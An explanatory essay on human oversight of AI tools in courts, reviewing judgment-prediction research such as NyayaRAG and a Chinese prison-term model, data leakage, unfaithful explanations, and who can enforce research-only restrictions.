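# Human Oversight of AI in Legal Decisions: Research Prototypes, Live Cases and Accountability

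## What the tools produce and what human review is for

Human oversight of AI in legal decisions means that a person, usually a judge, lawyer or official, checks an AI system's output before it affects anybody's rights. Courts and law firms already use AI for tasks ranging from sorting documents to drafting text. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of people who work in justice systems. Up to 44 per cent had used AI in their work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines on it.

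Academic researchers work on legal judgment prediction, the task of having a model predict a court's outcome from a text about the case. They build research prototypes, which are systems for testing a method that have not been validated or approved for use on real people's cases. The researchers often warn that the output is not legal advice and that nobody should use it in a live case without supervision by a qualified professional. A live case is a real, undecided matter whose outcome will bind or affect someone. A qualified professional is a person licensed or appointed to do legal work, such as a solicitor or a judge, who risks discipline for doing it badly. The warning is based on the assumption that this supervision protects the people in the case. That depends on what the tool produces and what the supervisor is there to do.

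### Four kinds of output

In a hypothetical dispute, a landlord asks a housing court to evict a tenant, Maria, who owes three months' rent. Maria admits the debt but says that the boiler failed in November, that she texted the letting agent about it four times, and that she spent the rent money on electric heaters. In this example, the law lets the judge refuse or suspend an unreasonable eviction.

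A risk-scoring tool would give the judge a number: 8 out of 10, say, for the chance that Maria falls into arrears again within a year. Software of this type compares a person's history and circumstances with records of many other people, and some American criminal courts use it when they decide on bail and sentence. The number is a forecast of conduct. It has no bearing on whether the landlord broke a duty to repair, and it can bring in things that nobody meant to consider. A postcode looks neutral but may stand in for ethnicity, a problem that the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* describes. (The commission advises the government of the Australian state of Victoria, and the *Principles* are a chapter of its 2026 report on AI in the courts.)

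An outcome predictor would forecast the court's decision, returning something like "eviction ordered, 81 per cent". Maria's adviser might use that figure to recommend that she settle, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*, an earlier consultation paper, lists savings in legal costs among the benefits. It also notes that in 2019 France banned analytics that profile individual judges, with prison terms of up to five years. The figure is an odd thing to give the judge, because it reflects how other judges ruled in cases whose texts resemble this one. If she follows it, her ruling will reinforce the same pattern in the data used to train the next model.

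A language model could go further and write a three-page judgment that sets out findings of fact, the relevant statute and some earlier cases, and concludes that eviction is reasonable. These models generate text that is statistically likely, given their training data and the request. A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Hallucinations have appeared in real judgments. A less visible problem is that the written reasons may not be what produced the result. A draft might say that Maria gave no proper notice of the fault because judgments against tenants often contain such a sentence.

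The last kind of output is research and summaries. The judge might get a list of decisions on repair duties and a one-page chronology of the file. These are often harmless, but the chronology could give the date of every missed payment and reduce the four texts to "tenant raised maintenance issues". The commission's consultation paper warns that a summary can indirectly shape the decision by omitting relevant facts or stressing immaterial ones.

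Each of these can serve as a decision aid, a tool whose output informs a human decision-maker but has no legal effect of its own. Courts disagree about which aids a judge may use. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, another chapter of the 2026 report, compares their rules. Judges in New South Wales may not use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence or proofread a draft judgment. Utah lets its judges use it to prepare draft documents. Hong Kong accepts its use for summaries, asks for extra caution with legal research and advises against using it for legal analysis. The Supreme Court of Victoria has since issued its own guidelines. Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* reports that they keep decisions for judges and allow court-approved tools for summaries,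 chronologies, research and proofreading.

In Maria's case, a summary may be no less risky than a draft, although most such rules treat summaries as less risky. A judge can at least disagree with a bad draft, but may never learn that the chronology is wrong.

### The person in the loop

The safeguard is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews each AI output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define the term more loosely, as an individual taking part in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require the individual to be effective, because laws often put a person into an automated process without making sure that the person can do anything useful.

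They also think the phrase "human in the loop" misleads. People choose the training data, set the question and decide whether to buy the system, and a rule about the last person in the chain overlooks everyone else. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. In their example, a lift has no human in the loop if the task is moving the cabin up and down, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing a floor. Similarly, if the court's software had used Maria's risk score to put her case on a list of ten-minute hearings, nobody would have been in the loop for that listing, even with a judge in the loop for the eviction. The listing might determine how much of her story the judge hears.

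Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what the human overseeing a system is for. They distinguish nine roles, some admirable and some not. A human may be there to correct the system, take over when it breaks down, justify its results, protect the dignity of the people affected, or carry the liability. A human may also be there to slow things down, link the system to its users, prove that somebody did something about the risks, or just keep a job. Five roles matter most in a courtroom.

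The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. When they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, and that 44 per cent were still wrong where a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may not have been comparable, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much reviewers helped.

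Human reviewers also have the separate job of supplying facts that the tool lacks. A medical program may rate an operation as safe on the assumption that the hospital can give a transfusion, but the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. The program made no mistake on the data it had. In the housing court, the judge learns about the heaters by asking Maria.

Human reviewers also exercise discretion. Even when every fact is settled, the law may permit two outcomes, so somebody has to decide whether eviction would be unreasonable. Crootof and colleagues treat discretion and finding missing facts together, as tailoring a general rule to a particular situation, but finding facts requires a hearing, whereas discretion requires authority and some protection for the person who uses it. Satterthwaite relays a concern of the UN Secretary-General that judges may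 face reprisals for an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.

To give reasons for a decision, the reviewer must understand how the system reached its result, but does not strictly need the power to change it. Without that understanding, the reviewer can only guess at the reasons afterwards.

Institutions can blame a person for a decision even if that person lacked the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold someone responsible who has all four. The literature calls a person who absorbs blame without them a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" if this shields the technology and the people behind it. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel after a confusing navigation system let its crew transfer steering control without knowing it. Ten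 sailors died. The navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail in ways the human could not have controlled, and that British and EU law risks making scapegoats of reviewers as a result.

A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. Maria's judge might remove an invented case from the draft and still not know about the four texts. She might hear about the texts and then adopt the recommended eviction without considering whether it was reasonable. She might write careful reasons for a result she never weighed. Each time, she signs the order and answers for it, which satisfies a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

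The jobs can also conflict, and people can cite one to hide another motive. A person whose presence shows respect for the parties may make the system less accurate. Professionals who want to keep their work have a strong incentive to describe it as error correction, a habit that Crootof and colleagues notice among doctors, fighter pilots and lawyers. The lawyers may still be right, but their incentive is a reason to ask which errors they catch.

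Even a conscientious reviewer faces two further difficulties. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The other is that someone who sees one case at a time cannot tell that a score runs too high for tenants from one district, because the pattern shows only across hundreds of files. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, therefore argued for shifting the emphasis from human to institutional oversight, in which a body tests, approves and monitors the system itself. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish a written justification for adopting an algorithm, including evidence that its planned human review works.

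### What a court owes the parties

Many organisations make decisions that hurt people, but courts differ in what the losing side can demand. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, guarantees a fair and public hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the committee that interprets the treaty regards the right to such a tribunal as absolute. Satterthwaite interprets the article as requiring access to a human judge, although the treaty does not contain those words. The Victorian courts take much the same view of their own work. An independent judge must be free of outside influence, but a company or ministry that designs a tool chooses data and settings that may tilt the result without the judge's knowledge.

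Judges also owe the parties reasons for their decisions. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, reasons serve five purposes. They let the parties see how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, show what the decision is based on, make the judge accountable, help others predict how similar cases will be decided, and allow an appeal court to find mistakes.

Stephen Gageler, chief justice of Australia's High Court, has said that a language model fed with the law reports could probably produce something that looks like a well-reasoned judgment of that court, and might soon predict outcomes about as well as an individual judge, or better. The objection to machine-written reasons therefore cannot rest on quality alone. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, bases her objection on process. She distinguishes the judgment that judges exercise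 from working out the probable result and from simulating the text of a decision. In UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals*, she argues that even perfect-looking output would leave "a process problem".

The duty to write reasons constrains human judges, even though they are opaque too and some surely decide on instinct and find the reasons later. A judge who cannot state a lawful ground for evicting Maria has to think again. That pressure weakens when a tool has already written the ground. UNESCO, in a passage that Satterthwaite reports, fears that judges could even end up using their reasons to justify why they did not follow the system.

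Accountability here means that an identifiable person or body must give reasons for a decision, answer challenges to it, and face consequences if it was wrongly made. Maria needs a decider she can name, that person's reasons, and a record of which tool the court used, what it produced and what the judge changed. She also needs a way to contest the decision, including any score behind it. If she wins, she needs a remedy, such as the return of her home or money in its place. Whoever was at fault should face some consequence, whether that is the judge, the court that bought the tool or the firm that sold it.

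The record is the easiest of these to lose, and contesting a decision is hard without it. New Zealand tells its judges that they need not disclose using a chatbot, while Colombia requires disclosure. The Victorian Law Reform Commission wants courts to notify people when AI has made or "materially influenced" a decision that significantly affects their rights. For tools that merely support the judge, it would have courts publish an inventory instead of requiring disclosure in each case. Under that scheme, the court would have to tell Maria about the chronology only if somebody classed it as a material influence, and the judge who relied on it would have no reason to think that it was.

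## NyayaRAG, a judgment predictor kept out of live cases

*NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the fuller versions of the researchers' warning. It describes a research prototype that predicts whether the Supreme Court of India will accept or reject an appeal, then writes a justification. "Nyaya" means justice, and RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to a language model's input so that the model can draw on more than its training. The team hoped that supplying statutes and earlier cases would reduce hallucinations. India has good reason to want help, since its courts have more than 51 million pending cases, according to *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026), a paper on a similar system.

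### How the system works

The team collected 56,387 Supreme Court documents, dated up to April 2024, from the legal search engine IndianKanoon. Judgments are long and a small model can process only a limited amount of text, so another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, first condensed about 5,000 of them for the tests.

The team then attached different combinations of legal material to each summary. The statutes and precedents were those cited in the judgment itself. Only the third kind of material, similar earlier cases, came from a search. Software converted every document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked the three earlier cases whose numbers were closest to those of the case in question.

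The team gave the bundle to LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model that they had not trained further on Indian law. The prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to act as a legal expert. The model returned 0 to predict that the court would reject the appeal, or 1 to predict that the court would accept it fully or partly, followed by an explanation.

The single-digit label doesn't show how much an appellant won, so winning on one minor point and winning everything are both recorded as 1. When a case joined several petitions with different results, the team counted the whole group as accepted if even one succeeded, so a petitioner who lost could appear in the data as a winner.

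### The ethics statement, clause by clause

Nigam and colleagues say they developed NyayaRAG "strictly for academic research purposes" and do not intend it for direct deployment in real legal settings. This statement of intent includes no instructions for lawyers who download the public code, and whether it binds anyone is a separate question. However, the researchers also write in the paper's introduction that frameworks like theirs can fit into existing legal systems without retraining the model.

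The team then states that the output is not legal advice, an official court prediction or a determinant of legal outcomes. The meaning of "legal advice" depends on how a country regulates its lawyers. Courts do not normally predict their own rulings, but the team told the model to emulate judicial writing, so a careless reader could think the output came from the court. Because the output does not determine legal outcomes, it is a decision aid at most.

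The NyayaRAG paper also says that qualified legal professionals should oversee any downstream use, meaning whatever other people do with the system, but it does not say what they should check. To verify a forecast of "rejected", a professional would have to read the file and research the law, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

The last sentence of the warning is the strongest and the easiest to misread. The authors "strongly discourage" use in live cases, policymaking or decisions that may affect people's rights "without appropriate human-in-the-loop supervision". That condition is most naturally read as applying to the whole list, so they are advising against unsupervised use in live cases, and a lawyer who reviewed each output would arguably meet the condition. Much depends on the word "appropriate", which they don't define.

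The human-in-the-loop condition barely makes sense for policymaking. Suppose a ministry ran NyayaRAG on ten thousand pending appeals and cut legal aid for the type of case with the worst forecasts. No single forecast would be applied to an individual, so a human in the loop would have nothing to approve or reject. Only institutional oversight, which the paper does not call for, could catch forecasts that underestimated one group of appellants' chances.

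The paper also does not cite error rates as a reason for the restriction. It says elsewhere that even rare reasoning errors may raise concerns about accountability, and NyayaRAG's errors are not rare.

### What the scores support

The table gives the results for appeals with a single outcome. Legal professionals scored a sample of the explanations from 1 to 10, and the last column shows how well they agreed with one another.

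| Input to the model | Accuracy (%) | Expert score (out of 10) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment | 62.27 | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Summary and statutes | 67.07 | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| Summary and cited precedents | 61.73 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Summary and three similar cases | 57.53 (doubtful) | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| Summary, statutes and cited precedents | 64.71 | 5.4 | 0.49 |
| Facts only | 51.13 | 4.5 | 0.34 |
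| Facts, statutes and cited precedents | 50.58 | 3.9 | 0.29 |

Even the best combination was wrong in about one appeal in three. With only the facts, the model was right 51.13 per cent of the time. That is close to useless, because a program that always gives the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least 50 per cent of the time.

The bottom row fits poorly with the paper's main claim that statutes and precedents improve prediction. Accuracy fell slightly when the team added them to the bare facts. Legal material helped only when the model also had a summary of the whole judgment, and even then precedents alone did not help.

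The row for similar cases is doubtful because its scores are identical to those that the paper reports for cited precedents in a second set of tests, on cases with mixed outcomes. In that second set, three of the four scores for similar cases match the single-outcome scores for cited precedents, so somebody probably pasted the figures into the wrong places. The fourth score is an F1 of 57.53, which is impossible with the reported precision of 41.92 and recall of 41.35. Precision is the share of a model's labels of one kind that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases of that kind that it finds, and F1 combines the two and can never exceed their average. The paper's comment that similar cases gave the best precision and recall for single-outcome appeals relies on the doubtful row, so it is safer to ignore that comment.

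Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). Raters who agree 60 per cent of the time, where chance alone would give 30 per cent, have a kappa of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can understate agreement on a ten-point scale, because it counts a 5 and a 6 as complete disagreement. But the paper also reports a correlation that allows for near misses, and that was only 0.42 to 0.61.

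The experts agreed least about explanations that the model generated from facts, statutes and precedents, the set-up closest to a live case. These experts are a safeguard in the ethics statement, but they often disagreed about how good the same explanation was.

### Text written after the decision

The instructions to the summarising model probably account for much of the gap between the upper and lower rows. They were to highlight the facts, the issues, the statutes, the reasoning behind the decision and the "Ruling by Present Court", so a summary may reveal the outcome that the predicting model is supposed to forecast. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the explanation for rejecting an appeal is partly that "the present court also dismissed the second appeals".

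The added material has a milder form of the same defect. Before the decision, lawyers can argue about which provisions apply but do not know which ones the court will cite. The team also searched its whole collection for similar cases and does not mention excluding judgments later than the appeal in question.

The prompt does not prove that every summary contained the ruling. If most did, 62 per cent is a poor score even for reading the ruling in the summary, and it is weaker still as evidence that the model can predict rulings.

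Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that information from after the moment of prediction gets into the input. In the eviction case, the judge might eventually write that Maria gave no proper notice of the broken boiler, and a model given that sentence would predict eviction with some confidence. But on the morning of the hearing, the judge has not yet written it, and there are only four text messages and an argument about whether they count as notice. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) makes the general point that legal facts are what a judge finds proved after hearing the evidence, and that judges usually settle them only when they reach judgment.

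Deleting the verdict is therefore not enough. Mahari, Ash and colleagues argue in *The Law and NLP* (2023) that judges tend to write up the facts with the outcome in mind. A judge who has decided to evict Maria, for example, has little reason to say much about the heaters.

The defect is widespread. Medvedeva and McBride, in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7 per cent actually predicted court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) also criticises studies that "predict" a verdict from text that includes it.

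Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much leakage can contribute. They used short summaries of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims, which were supposed to leave out the result. Their best simple model predicted outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases. They used a language model to help identify 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to".

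The full model had an average F1 score of 62.27 across wins, losses and other results. A model limited to the 200 giveaway phrases scored 56.07. Two specialists in employment law, working from the same summaries, scored about 51, lower than both models.

In the same experiment, the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, and its score fell only to 61.62. They conclude that published judgments contain a useful signal and that researchers can keep using them after an audit.

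That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the whole field is worthless, but 61.62 is still not a forecasting score, because the remaining text was written by people who knew the result. The list of phrases is also rough. A law professor who checked a sample agreed with the language model's sorting only 53 per cent of the time, and one of the supposed giveaways, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name of a claim over unpaid wages.

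Documents written before the decision provide a better test. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports forecasts of a win, a loss or a settlement, based on court filings that predate the outcome. About 60 per cent were correct, compared with 45 per cent for always predicting the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were correct 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but only about one document in twenty produced such a forecast. Forecasting outcomes before a decision therefore seems possible, but it is reliable for only a small share of disputes.

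### Why the explanation may not be the cause

A supervising lawyer who distrusts the 0 can read NyayaRAG's justification and judge for herself, but the written reasons cannot have led to the prediction. The prompt requires the prediction first, and only then the reasoning "that led you to your prediction". A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what precedes it, so the 0 or 1 is already written when the explanation starts.

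The paper's sample outputs show that the model's label and explanation can contradict each other. One appeal concerned a deed by which members of a family gave up their rights in a property. Given the summary and the statutes, the model answered "rejected", on the ground that the deed was a valid release of rights. When precedents were added, the label was again "rejected", but the explanation began by saying that the appeal is accepted, and gave the same reason in nearly the same words. It then discussed transparency in elections, which had no bearing on the dispute.

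A supervisor would catch the second version. The first gives her much less evidence of a problem, because a tidy explanation reads the same whether or not it is related to what produced the label.

By contrast, anybody can inspect what causes the forecasts of the phrase-weighing model that Watson and colleagues built. The phrase "claimant failed to" pushes the forecast towards a loss, but no judge could give the presence of that phrase as a reason for dismissing a claim. A language model may depend on equally shallow cues and still produce three fluent paragraphs about the law.

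Researchers can test whether a stated reason influenced the forecast by changing it in the input and running the model again. For instance, they could remove the valid release from the summary and see whether the forecast changes. Nigam and colleagues report no such test. Their experts rated explanations for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness, but these ratings don't show whether the stated reasons caused the forecast.

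Vichara has the same gap, though its explanations are more polished. In its final stage, a language model is given the predicted outcome and asked to write an explanation that fits it. Three practising advocates rated how well the explanations connected the facts to the outcome, and the best version averaged 4.96 out of 5. Nair and Anish showed that their system can write persuasive explanations for outcomes it has already predicted. A persuasive explanation for a wrong prediction is more dangerous than a clumsy one because it makes a busy supervisor more prone to automation bias.

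### How the 2026 papers word their limits

In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the statement closest to the Indian one. Their system searches Chinese statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines, then gives the offence, the applicable article and the prison term. They intend it "solely for research" and say it is not legal advice or a substitute for qualified professionals and judges.

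The paper also lists requirements for any deployment: validation in the jurisdiction concerned, privacy safeguards, an assessment of bias and "meaningful human oversight". This list improves on the Indian wording because a lawyer who reviews one output at a time cannot do most of those things. The results suggest a reason for the paper's caution. The system predicted the right charge in 79.4 per cent of single-defendant cases but the right prison term in only 22.1 per cent.

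Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, do not confine their system to research. They call it an assistant that offers suggestions, and want human judges to remain the "final safeguard". The software simulates a court with a clerk, a research assistant, a judge who drafts, a supervisor who passes or rejects the draft, and a presiding judge. A real judge would normally receive a ruling that the simulated supervisor had already approved, which seems likely to make her less watchful.

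The VERDICT team tested its system on judgments from after 1 January 2025, too recent for the underlying models to have seen in training. Nigam and colleagues did not take this precaution. It deals with memorised outcomes, but not with the problem that courts may write up the facts after reaching a decision. VERDICT chose the right bracket for the prison term in 45.68 per cent of those cases. This figure cannot be compared with LegalEvolver's because the two teams tested on different selections of cases.

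In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) give a different kind of reason, which is that South Korea's constitution allows only authorised people to judge guilt. They offer their system as support for lawyers looking for overlooked innocence.

Jeong and Lee point out that the "facts" in criminal datasets usually follow the prosecution's account. On a set of real Korean judgments, an earlier system found guilty 82.93 per cent of the defendants whom the courts had acquitted. Jeong and Lee added a simulated defence lawyer that challenges each step of the reasoning. With one model, this reduced the rate to 16.69 per cent, but the system also cleared 31.29 per cent of the defendants whom the courts had convicted. With GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, it still found 58.46 per cent of the acquitted defendants guilty.

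Nair and Anish set no limit on use. Their ethical statement covers the public origin of the data and the consent of the three advocates. In the introduction, they suggest that such systems could help courts prioritise appeals and support judicial decisions.

Vichara's accuracy of 81.62 per cent is far higher than NyayaRAG's, but it depends on reading the court's decision. The system finds the passages in which the present court decides the issues, condenses them into a statement of the ruling, and compares that statement with what the appellant wanted. This is a sensible way to label finished judgments. It cannot work on a pending appeal, where the court has not yet ruled, so a registry could not use it to rank its backlog. Among these four papers, Vichara has the method furthest from forecasting and is the only one without a warning.

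### What better models could fix

Some reasons for caution should weaken as the technology improves. NyayaRAG runs on a small model from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, so 67 per cent is not the limit. Software can check whether a cited case exists. Fixing leakage requires different data more than a better model, and courts could help by giving researchers claim forms and other filings from before the decision. Once a system has predicted the outcomes of undecided cases correctly for several years, inaccuracy will no longer be a good reason to keep it out of court.

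Nigam and colleagues accept that their system may inherit prejudice from the judgments it draws on. A system that predicted those courts' decisions more accurately would also reproduce their prejudice more closely.

A higher benchmark score also does not give anyone the authority to choose between errors. Jeong and Lee built a milder version of their defence lawyer. It did better on convictions in two test sets, but on the real Korean judgments it convicted 58.84 per cent of innocent defendants, up from 16.69 per cent with the original. Unless a system makes no mistakes, somebody has to choose between settings like these, and so decide how many wrongful convictions a society will tolerate. A research group can measure the trade-off but has no mandate to decide it. A legislature might have one, within the constitution.

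Nigam and colleagues and Nair and Anish report that the lawyers who rated explanations took part voluntarily. They do not mention asking the litigants for consent, which is normal for public judgments whose outcome cannot change. A party to a live case is in a different position, because a failed experiment could make her lose the appeal.

The appellant is also entitled to the judge's own reasons. Bennett Moses's objection about process would still apply to a system that predicted 99 in 100 Supreme Court decisions correctly. It would also apply if a qualified professional merely approved the output, because neither the system nor the professional would have weighed the appellant's arguments.

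## The prison-term prediction paper and who may limit research

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that predicts how many months in prison a Chinese court will impose for each charge against a defendant. The paper recommends using the model in court, whereas the NyayaRAG team, six years later, wanted to keep its system out of court. Four of the paper's five authors worked for Gridsum, a company in Beijing. The paper was published at EMNLP, a large conference on computer processing of human language, and started a dispute about whether researchers should publish such work at all and who may stop them.

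### A sentence for each charge

The team took 238,749 criminal cases from the website where the Supreme People's Court publishes judgments from across the country. They extracted the prosecution's accusation, the charges and the prison term for each charge from every case. In the paper's example, a man named Cui got into a conflict in a bar, refused to cooperate at the police station and bit an officer on the arm. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

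The model processes the accusation separately for each charge. It turns every word into a list of numbers, and a "gate" multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the charge. For obstructing public affairs, the gates should keep the words about the bite and suppress those about the bar. Three rounds of this filtering worked best. The model then predicts a term of 1 to 240 months.

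To predict the total sentence, the team averaged the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, with a cap of 240 months. For Cui, that gives (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months. The team used this formula as a simple substitute for the rules in Chinese law for combining sentences.

The model predicted the exact term for 8.92 per cent of charges and came within 20 per cent of it for 42.61 per cent. For a five-year sentence, that margin covers predictions from four to six years. The best of the four models that the team adapted for comparison came within 20 per cent for 39.89 per cent of charges.

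The main input, the accusation, is less compromised than NyayaRAG's because prosecutors make it before the court rules. But the team took the list of charges from the judgment, so the model receives the charges on which the court convicted the defendant. Every case in the data also ended in a prison term, so the model cannot forecast an acquittal. And the accusation gives only the prosecution's side. Chen and colleagues examined 100 cases to learn what caused errors and found that some accusations left out facts needed for sentencing, such as a recent earlier conviction, which calls for a heavier sentence.

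The paper's ethics section discusses discrimination in past sentences and the danger that judges will rely on the system too much. It recommends using the system only in the "Review Phase", when other judges check a presiding judge's result, and calls it "one anonymous checker". This is more careful than showing the trial judge a number before she decides. But if reviewers queried every term that differed from the model's prediction by more than 20 per cent, the test results suggest they would query 57 per cent of terms, even if every judge sentenced exactly as the judges in the data did. Reviewers would probably learn to ignore the warnings, or trial judges would learn to avoid them by sentencing close to the model's predictions. A defendant would also find it hard to challenge an anonymous checker.

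### The objection and the reply

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used the paper as a test case for what the field should allow. They noted that Chen and colleagues had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, which could identify somebody from an ethnic minority or a thinly populated area. Chen and colleagues also mentioned no ethics review and no contact with defendants or court officials. Leins and colleagues worried too that the dataset would go on listing people as guilty after a court had overturned their convictions.

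Their larger objection is to the use of the sentencing model, even for its intended purpose. They ask how much weight judges should give it and what biases it has learned, and they think it arguable that algorithms should have no part in decisions about human freedom. Critics of research often point instead to dual use, where somebody uses a system for a purpose it wasn't built for. Leins and colleagues give the example of a Dutch virologist who made bird flu transmissible between ferrets and had to apply for an export licence before publishing.

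Leins and colleagues are less sure who should decide. The conference's 2019 call for papers contained no ethical rule for reviewers to apply. They doubt that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, should act as gatekeeper or has the resources to do so. They suggest a structured description of every new dataset and perhaps a risk assessment for released code and models. They do not say that the conference should have rejected the paper.

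The reply came from Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), a legal scholar and a computer scientist who had co-written a paper on predicting rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They argue in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* that academic freedom should count as a value in its own right, and that research should go ahead unless objectors can show that harm is a real probability. They thought the chance of an unacceptable use of this model was small, if not "almost completely theoretical", but admitted that they were not experts on Chinese law or politics.

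They also object to applying one region's norms to everyone. The European Union and Australia protect personal data strictly, but many countries do not, and there is a long-standing argument for naming people in judgments because open trials let the public see how the state uses force against individuals. Finally, they object to moralism, comparing a research community that demands goals beyond the pursuit of truth to a state that tells its citizens how to live.

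The reply is strongest on privacy. The court caused most of the exposure by putting the judgments online, although a research copy would remain unchanged if the court later removed or corrected a judgment. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras go too far in adding that these were a supreme court's final rulings and so very unlikely to be reopened. The website carries judgments from courts at every level, and a supreme court is unlikely to handle a case like the one-year prison sentence for biting a policeman.

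Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's argument is weakest on how the research is used. They treat deployment in court as something that might eventually happen, but Chen and colleagues had recommended it in the paper itself. Worrying about deployment is not moralism, because Tsarapatsanis and Aletras accept that freedom stops where harm to others begins, and an unjustified year in prison is clearly a harm. Their burden of proof is also awkward, because defendants usually don't know which courts a software company is talking to, while the company does.

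Separating publication from use resolves much of the disagreement. Academic freedom is a good reason to let Chen and colleagues publish their method and its error rates, which their critics also need, but it doesn't give anyone a right to try the method on defendants.

### Modelling lawyers instead of judges

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) proposes changing what researchers build. Most legal datasets consist of judgments, so a model trained on them imitates a judge. In common-law countries such as England and India, judges also make law, because later courts must follow their rulings. A faulty system in the courts could therefore spread its errors through precedent. The parties also could not take their case to a competitor.

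A lawyer's tool has a more measurable aim, to persuade judges. If it fails, the client can hold the firm liable or go elsewhere. Valvoda and colleagues accept that better models may overcome some obstacles to automating judges, such as poor explanations, but they don't expect any technical advance to remove the concentration of power or the difficulty of saying who is responsible.

They propose collecting briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit, and training models on them too. A lawyer could then estimate the chance of winning with a particular argument. Using briefs would also reduce leakage, since lawyers write them before the ruling.

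The ethical argument is harder to apply to Chinese criminal trials. Past cases do not bind Chinese courts as they bind English ones, and one of the lawyers is a prosecutor, who works for the state and has no client who could switch to another firm. A prosecutor who used the model to decide what sentence to demand might affect the defendant as much as a judge who used it. The proposal makes good sense for defence lawyers, although Valvoda and colleagues concede that one or two suppliers could dominate the market.

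### Who can enforce a research-only restriction

A prototype stays out of live cases only if somebody has both the power and a reason to keep it out.

| Restriction | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Nobody, unless a licence or contract repeats it | Nobody |
| Licence with use restrictions | The copyright holder, by suing | People who use the licensed code or data |
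| Gated access | The data provider | People who signed the agreement |
| Conference ethics review | The programme committee | Authors, before publication |
| Legal ban | Prosecutors and courts | Anyone the statute covers |

Nigam and colleagues put NyayaRAG's data and code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, but name no licence where they announce this or in the ethics statement. Without a licence, outsiders generally have no permission under copyright law to reuse the work, even for research. Many people download such files anyway. *65% of 4,893 Indic-language datasets declare no license* (2026), a scan of the sharing site Hugging Face, found that datasets with no declared licence accounted for 46 per cent of downloads.

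NyayaRAG's first author previously uploaded L-NLProc's *PredEx_Results*, a dataset from an earlier judgment-prediction project, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not rule out use in live cases. BharatGen, an Indian initiative that supplied computing power for NyayaRAG, describes a related prediction model whose authors call for human oversight. Anyone can also find that model on Hugging Face.

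A licence could forbid use in live cases. A standard "non-commercial" clause would be a poor choice, because it would stop a software firm but a court or ministry could argue that it sells nothing. A clause that explicitly banned use in live cases would be better, but the researchers would have to notice the breach and pay for a lawsuit, possibly against a public body in their own country. A determined user could also recreate the model without the licensed files, since the paper explains the method and the judgments are public.

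When access to a dataset is gated, the provider at least knows who has the data. The *Cambridge Law Corpus*, a collection of more than 250,000 British cases, offers 15 of them to everybody and restricts the full set to research. COLIEE, a competition in searching and analysing legal texts, requires users to sign a memorandum that limits the data to research and obliges them to produce a list of users on request. These agreements bind the people who sign them, but a model trained on the data may pass to someone who has never seen the agreement.

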